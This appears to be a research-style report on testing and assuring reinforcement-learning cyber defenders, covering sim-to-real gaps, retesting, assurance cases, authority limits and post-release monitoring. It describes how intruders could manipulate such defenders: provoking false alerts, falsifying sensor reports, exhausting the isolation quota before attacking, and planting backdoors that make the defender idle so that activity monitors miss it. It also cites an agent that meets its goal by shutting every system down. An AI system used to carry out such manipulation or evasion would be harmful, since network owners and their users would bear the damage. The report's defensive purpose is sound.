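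False alerts caused much of the damage. When Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker, the chance of a false alert for each attack step was 1.7% per time step without users and 3.3% with them, both higher than the 1% used in training. When the better RL defender faced the guided attacker, adding users hardly changed the harm the attacker did, but it raised the penalty for the defender's own actions from 1,541 to 4,157. An intruder might deliberately cause the same effect by imitating busy users.

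Lore may already have done something similar by accident. In exploratory mode, it scanned office machines that it could not capture, which set off alerts there. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this is why adding users made less difference against the exploratory attacker. An attacker that set off alerts deliberately to mislead the defender might do considerably more harm.

Researchers in a UK defence programme also moved a defender from the simulator PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, a report on the programme describes some success after a great deal of engineering work.

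### Working alongside commercial security products

Company machines usually already run endpoint detection and response software, which detects and blocks attacks. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested defenders alongside one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR. Their defenders were language models that chose the product's settings, so the results provide little evidence about RL policies, but any defender on such a network would face the same conditions. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the automated attacker they used.

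They ran 20 attacks on eight machines. The product reports some blocks only once an hour for each process, and neither of the two main rules the defenders switched on recorded a block within a minute of a matching attack. The median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. Part of this gap may not be delay, since most of the blocks recorded by one rule came from harmless Windows activity. Either way, an RL defender that had learned to expect prompt, relevant alerts would not have received them.

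The product also acts on its own. Across the attacks after the defenders had changed the settings, its automation accounts for 4,707 recorded blocks and the defenders' rules for 51. Hourly reporting undercounts the latter, but a tester who counted all blocks together would credit the defender with the product's work.

This automation was also unstable. In two baseline attacks run two days apart with the same settings, it recorded 111 blocks and then 991. Leftover alerts from earlier attacks may explain part of the increase, because they make the product treat machines as riskier. But after the researchers began clearing these alerts fully, the next two baselines still differed, with 2 blocks and 71.

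### Whether resistance to manipulation carries over

None of these experiments tested whether a defender that resists manipulation in a simulator also resists it on a more realistic network. Nyberg and colleagues tested ordinary performance, Saika and colleagues transferred attackers rather than defenders, and Prinos and Brush studied a different kind of defender. Good ordinary performance on a cyber range does not show that a defender resists manipulation, because the scripted attackers there do not look for weaknesses in its policy.

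A direct test would run the same defender with and without a manipulation in both places. If m is the share of episodes in which the attacker succeeds with the manipulation and c is the share without it, the tester would compare

m_sim − c_sim with m_range − c_range

These differences are easier to compare than scores, because the two environments may count points differently. If the manipulation does less harm on the range, that may be only because the attack relied on the simulator's timing, so the tester should let the attacker adjust to the range before concluding that the defender is safe. Repeating the comparison with several defenders would show whether they at least rank in the same order in both environments.

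Such a test is feasible. The tester needs about 60 episodes with the manipulation and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attacker's success rate from 10% to 30%. Nyberg and colleagues ran slightly more than 120 episodes in total, each taking two hours plus half an hour for the network to settle. At that rate, 120 episodes run one at a time would take less than two weeks for one defender and one manipulation.

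### New attacker actions and other reasons to retest

Even a realistic test becomes outdated when attackers adopt new techniques. Potteiger and colleagues studied this by adding two attacker actions to CAGE 2. One floods a machine with traffic to disrupt its services. The other is a quieter break-in that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

No existing attacker used these actions, so the researchers trained new ones. They rewarded each attacker for progress through a behaviour tree, which divides a task into stages and tracks which have succeeded. When flooding was available, the first stage was to flood at least three machines to distract the defender. The attacker then had to reach an enterprise server, then the operational server, and keep disrupting the operational server. The table shows how KEEP, the graph-based defender, performed before and after further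 training. The percentages are the share of steps at which the trained attacker disrupted the operational server.

| Actions added | KEEP against B-line | KEEP against trained attacker | Retrained KEEP against trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −14.9 | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −14.9 | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Quiet break-in | −14.9 | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
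| Both | −14.9 | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

The scripted attacker B-line gives the same score in every row because it never uses the new actions. Repeating the old test after these techniques appeared would have shown no change, even though KEEP had become highly vulnerable.

When a defender fails against an attacker that has a new action, the new action may not be the cause. The Cardiff defender that won CAGE 2 let a trained attacker disrupt the server at 66% of steps using only the original actions. It failed mainly because the attacker was better, so a tester should train attackers with and without the new action before attributing a failure to that action.

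Retraining KEEP worked well against the attackers it trained on and lowered its scores against B-line by 3 to 10 points. But Potteiger and colleagues did not train a fresh attacker against the retrained defender, so its new weaknesses are unknown. The experiment also ran entirely in simulation.

A retest is necessary when a change affects the policy, what attackers can do, what the defender observes, or what its actions achieve:

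| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| Developers retrain the policy | Everything |
| Attackers gain a new kind of action | The defender against new attackers trained to use it |
| The owner changes sensors, detection rules or log-reading software | Alert errors and delays, then evasion and deception |
| The defender gains a new action | Whether an attacker can provoke that action to do harm |
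| Another automated security tool changes | Attacks with both tools running |
| The network or its users move outside the tested range | The new conditions, with and without manipulation |

Small changes within the tested range may not need a full retest. Nyberg and colleagues removed machines from a set of three before some episodes and found no significant effect on any defender. But those machines were not on the guided attacker's route, so removing a more important one could still affect the defenders.

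Regularly replaying a fixed attack can detect changes the owner may not know about, such as an update to a vendor's automation. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to check network changes proposed by language models. It runs the same attack before and after each change on an emulated network with real firewall, switch and router software, then checks that machines can still reach each other and the internet. Of 1,782 attempted changes, 46.7% hindered the attack without breaking these connections.

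Because the attack stays the same, a different result probably comes from the network or its defences. The method excludes adaptive attackers by design, so an owner who relied on it alone would miss the kind of failure Potteiger and colleagues found in KEEP. The owner could replay the attack weekly as a low-effort alarm, and search for attacks again whenever the results shift or a new attacker technique appears.

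## What evidence would justify deployment

Before deploying a defender, somebody has to explain why its separate test results for poisoning, evasion and transfer together justify letting it act on a particular network. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing so that other people can check each step.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) takes its definition from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw such arguments as diagrams. Under that definition, the argument must show that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case has these parts:

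- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this defender reduces the harm from intrusions".
- The context gives the conditions under which the claim has to hold, including the policy version, the network and the threat model.
- The argument divides the claim into subclaims and explains why they are enough to support it.
- The evidence is whatever supports a subclaim, such as test results or training records.
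- Recorded doubts, called defeaters, are reasons why a step might be wrong.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. One possible defeater, or doubt about the argument, is that it considers only monetary harm. The safety case is incomplete until somebody answers such a doubt. If nobody can, whoever approves the system should at least accept the risk openly.

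Safety engineers have used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for years. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), evidence from 2014 indicated that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Its use in security is newer, but ISO 21434, a standard for road vehicles, now requires cybersecurity arguments.

### Guidance for learned policies

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates and a process for collecting evidence as developers build a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to RL. The adapted process has six stages, which run from setting the scope and safety requirements, through planning, training and verification, to deployment. An independent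 team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it, so the developers can't tune the policy to pass.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. In at least 60% of missions, the vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

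| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the planning stage.

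Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that individual missions stay under 20. An acceptance criterion should therefore allow for sampling error and apply to the quantity that matters, which is often not the average.

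The method deals with accidents and has no attacker in it. A case for a cyber defender needs a threat model as well.

### A case for isolating workstations

Suppose a company with 1,000 workstations wants an RL defender to isolate any that an intruder may have taken over. The numbers in this example are invented, and a hospital or a bank would choose different ones.

The main claim is that version 3.2 of the defender reduces the harm from intrusions on this network, and that an intruder who manipulates it can cause only limited disruption. In the threat model, the intruder controls up to five workstations, can falsify their reports, and has practised against a copy of the product. The intruder cannot alter the event database or the defender's training.

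A filter program between the policy and the network enforces the defender's limits. It rejects any action on a server or a workstation on the protected list, and allows at most 40 isolations a day. It reconnects each isolated workstation after 30 minutes unless a person extends the isolation.

A defender can do harm by failing to stop an intruder or by disrupting users. The filter limits disruption whatever the policy does, and engineers can test it like any other software. The rest of the argument depends on five subclaims:

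| Subclaim | Evidence | Criterion | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tampered with the training or the weights | Provenance records and a backdoor search | All file fingerprints match. The search finds all 20 backdoors planted in test copies, and none in the product | A data source nobody can identify, or a kind of trigger the search never tries |
| False reports from five workstations rarely lead to theft | The strongest evasion attack found, adapted to this policy | At most 21 thefts of a protected file in 300 new episodes | A sensor outside the five workstations that the intruder can also falsify |
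| Attackers who adapt to the defender rarely succeed | Attackers trained by several methods, plus hand-written ones | At most 21 thefts in 300 new episodes against the worst of them | An outside team that finds a better attack |
| These results carry over to the company's network | The most damaging attacks, repeated on an emulated copy of the network | At most 2 thefts in 61 episodes | Alerts that arrive later on the live network than on the copy |
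| Staff can recover from a fooled defender | Unannounced drills | Staff switch it off and reconnect every workstation within 15 minutes in all 30 drills | Drills held only in office hours, or isolated machines that cannot receive the order to reconnect |

The limit of 21 thefts in 300 episodes is based on accepting a theft rate below 10%. A defender whose true rate is 10% or more would pass less than 5% of the time. The 61 emulated episodes give the same confidence and would take less than a week at two and a half hours each, the time Nyberg and colleagues needed on their cyber range. But a defender whose true theft rate is 7% would fail the 300-episode test almost half the time, so a supplier needs a defender with a rate well below the limit or needs to run more episodes.

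The episodes have to be new, to remove the bias that comes from picking the worst attack out of many. Finding all 20 planted backdoors shows, with 95% confidence, that the search finds at least 86% of backdoors like those, but it gives no assurance about other kinds.

The case for deployment also needs a comparison with the company's current defenses. If thefts happen in 8% of intrusions with the defender and 5% without it, the defender meets the criterion but the main claim fails.

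### The harm a fooled defender can do

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) warn in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that a defender could do damage by overreacting to imagined threats. In their simplest example, an agent whose goal is to keep malware off every system achieves it by turning them all off. An intruder may want this kind of overreaction.

Suppose an intruder triggers convincing alerts on 300 workstations. Without the filter, the defender might isolate all of them, and if each user waits two hours for help, the company loses 600 hours of work. The filter limits the defender to 40 half-hour isolations a day, so the company loses at most 20 hours of work a day.

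The 20 hours could still fall on the people whose work would suffer most. Isolating the whole finance team during the last half hour before a payment deadline would take up little working time but do a lot of damage. The list of protected workstations therefore has to change with the business calendar, and the company should limit how many people in any one team can be offline at once.

The daily limit also creates a weakness. An intruder can provoke 40 isolations in the morning and attack in the afternoon, when the defender has none left. The filter could alert a person after the 20th isolation and reserve some of the remaining 20 for workstations that contact a protected server. The weakness would remain at night, when nobody may answer the alert, and should be recorded in the case for deployment.

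### How much evidence is enough

A fixed benchmark threshold, such as a CAGE 4 score better than −200, can rule out poor defenders but can't show that a good one resists manipulation. It is the easiest standard to apply, costs little, treats every supplier alike and leaves little room for argument. But developers can train towards a known test, and Rice and colleagues found that a harsher attacker multiplied the losses of two good defenders about sixfold. The National Academies also found that the benchmark datasets used in research on attacks against AI are inadequate for simulating operational attacks.

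A defender's worst performance within a stated threat model is closer to what a buyer needs to know, because an intruder will look for the worst case too. Stating the threat model also shows the buyer which assumptions the result depends on. However, testers know only the worst attack found so far, and another may do far more damage, as the hand-written Wrecker did to KEEP. The National Academies also say that defences trained against known attacks are not effective against novel ones. Testers can reply that a strong search by an independent team is still far better evidence than a benchmark score, but a buyer could reasonably ask how extensive the search was before relying on the result.

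Formal guarantees also cover inputs that nobody has tried. They work well for simple, explicit properties, such as that the filter blocks actions that would isolate a server. Existing certificates for the policy itself cover small changes to observations in games and control tasks, not real actions on a network.

A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, which may not be the one they intended. In the vehicle example, Imrie and colleagues define state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the printed formulas swap them. Taken literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but a real deployment case would need someone to check the formulas as carefully as the proof.

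The remaining position is to restrict the defender's authority so that its actions can do only limited harm, even if an attacker manipulates it. This limit holds even if nobody found the attack beforehand or someone poisoned the training, but it doesn't cover harm from inaction. If an intruder tricks the defender into treating an intrusion as normal activity, the company depends on its staff and other security tools, which may detect less than they did before the defender was deployed.

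Limits also make the defender less useful. Suppose an unrestricted defender saves 300 hours of work in an ordinary intrusion but costs 600 if the intruder manipulates it, and false alarms between intrusions cost another 50. If q is the share of intrusions that involve manipulation, the average gain per intrusion is

300(1 − q) − 600q − 50 = 250 − 900q

A limited defender might save only 200 hours in an ordinary intrusion, but manipulation costs no more than 20 if the intrusion lasts a day. With the same false alarms, its average gain is

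200(1 − q) − 20q − 50 = 150 − 220q

The unrestricted defender does more harm than good if intruders manipulate it in more than 28% of intrusions, and the limited one does so only above 68%. The limited defender is the better choice above about 15%. Nobody can estimate the real share because there is no record of real attacks on RL defenders, and it would probably rise as such defenders became common.

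Strict demands for evidence also carry a risk. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that a single attacker can deploy automation with little infrastructure, while defenders need extensive integration, validation and coordination. A company that waits for proof of robustness may meanwhile suffer many attacks that a limited defender would have contained.

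For now, an assurance case should rely mainly on limiting the defender's authority, because those limits bound the damage it can do even if the other evidence is wrong. Worst-case tests then help decide how much authority the defender can have. A defender that can only isolate a few workstations for half an hour needs much weaker evidence of robustness than one that can disconnect a data centre.

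### What institutions have produced

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme ran for four years and ended in March 2025. It funded more than £20 million of research, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the development work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, developed the programme's test-and-evaluation process, which has six phases and repeated cycles of evaluation and refinement. QinetiQ also independently evaluated defenders that other companies had trained.

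QinetiQ measured how well users of a military communication network could achieve their objectives. It compared normal operation with operation under attack, tested whether the defender could restore the network, and checked what harm the defender did when there was no attack. A network's owner can interpret this measure more easily than a reward. The table applies this measure to an invented network and adds a case QinetiQ doesn't list, in which the defender is manipulated.

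| Condition | Messages delivered on time |
| --- | --- |
| No attack, no defender | 98% |
| No attack, defender running | 95% |
| Attack, no defender | 60% |
| Attack, defender running | 85% |
| Attack, manipulated defender running | 50% |

Here the defender lowers users' score by 3 points on a day without an attack and recovers 25 of the 38 points lost to an ordinary attack. When an intruder manipulates it, users are 10 points worse off than with no defender.

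QinetiQ lists acceptance frameworks as work still to be done, so the programme produced a way to measure defenders but no published pass mark. Testing against human attackers was also at an early stage. A few months before the programme ended, Frazer-Nash wrote in the newsletter that the first exercise with a human red team was still to come.

In a study published jointly by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, Lohn and colleagues draw on interviews with 23 experts. They ask policymakers to set thresholds for authorising autonomous defenders, matched to the risk of the decisions the defenders may take, but propose no numerical thresholds themselves. They suggest levels of autonomy like those for self-driving vehicles, which could change with the threat. They also list requirements such as audit logs and a person's ability to redirect or stop the system.

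The National Academies recommend that the US Air Force measure how much performance a system loses when its developers make it more robust. They also recommend that it apply "zero trust" to AI systems, which means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. They give no acceptance threshold for either. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides terms for describing a threat model, but it also gives no acceptance threshold.

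The EU AI Act's legal duties probably don't apply to the defender in the worked case. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it sets no numeric threshold. High-risk systems include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count.

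A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding. The exclusion also might not apply to a product with a second purpose, such as one that shuts down a pump to protect workers as well as to stop an intruder. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Of these documents, only Imrie and colleagues' study includes measurable criteria, and they apply only to its example vehicle, so a company that wants to deploy a defender has to set its own. The need for such criteria is likely to grow, since Bates and colleagues argue that the duty to test defenders before deployment increases as simulators come closer to real networks.

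### Evidence after release

A company can extend the defender's authority in stages:

1. The defender recommends isolations, and staff act on their own judgement.
2. It isolates a workstation after a person approves.
3. It acts alone, up to five times a day.
4. It acts alone, up to the full limit of 40.

The early stages provide good evidence about false alarms. If the defender recommends ten isolations a day, staff can review 300 in a month. These stages provide much less evidence about manipulation, because an intruder can't learn anything from a defender that never acts. Waiting for approval also slows the defender, so results from the second stage may understate how well it would contain a fast attack.

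Evidence from real intrusions builds up slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the defender fails in less than 10% of intrusions, a company needs 29 intrusions in a row without a failure. At four intrusions a year, this would take more than seven years, and the defender's policy and the attackers would both have changed by then, so most of the evidence has to come from regular exercises with a human red team.

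A monitor can detect behaviour outside set limits, such as a sudden rise in isolations, and take control from the policy. The National Academies consider it impossible in practice to test for every backdoor trigger. They recommend using a simulated backdoor attack to make the AI fail and checking that the monitor detects the failure. In the worked case, testers could do this with one of the 20 copies that contain planted backdoors. The test should include a backdoor that makes the defender do nothing, because a monitor that looks only for unusual activity would miss it.

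The company also needs a rule for reducing the defender's authority. For example, the defender could go back to needing approval whenever staff find that more than five isolations in a week were mistakes. An intruder might provoke such mistakes to slow the defender down, so the rule should bring in more people, not just switch the defender off, and staff should treat every reduction as a possible attack.

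After an incident, reviewers need to know what the defender observed, which version was running, what action it chose and whether the filter allowed that action. Imrie and colleagues point out that a log of an RL system's errors has to cover sequences of states, because the mistake may come long before the visible failure. Reviewers can feed the recorded observations to a frozen copy of the policy and find where a different alert would have changed its choice. The company should fix the sensors if the alerts were wrong, but if they were accurate and the policy still chose badly, it should reduce the policy's authority and search for similar attacks before restoring that authority.

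Some changes don't show up in the policy file. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* describes a way for operators to change a defender's priorities during an incident without retraining it. The method mixes the trained policy with a second one that favours, say, keeping services available:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

With α at 0 the defender follows its training, and with α at 1 it follows only the second policy. Adjusting α could be very useful when an attack threatens an important service, but moving it from 0 to 0.5 can change many decisions while the fingerprint of the trained weights stays the same. The assurance case should therefore state which values of α operators may use, and the tests should cover that whole range. Any change to the range, the policy, the sensors or the attackers' methods is a reason to retest.
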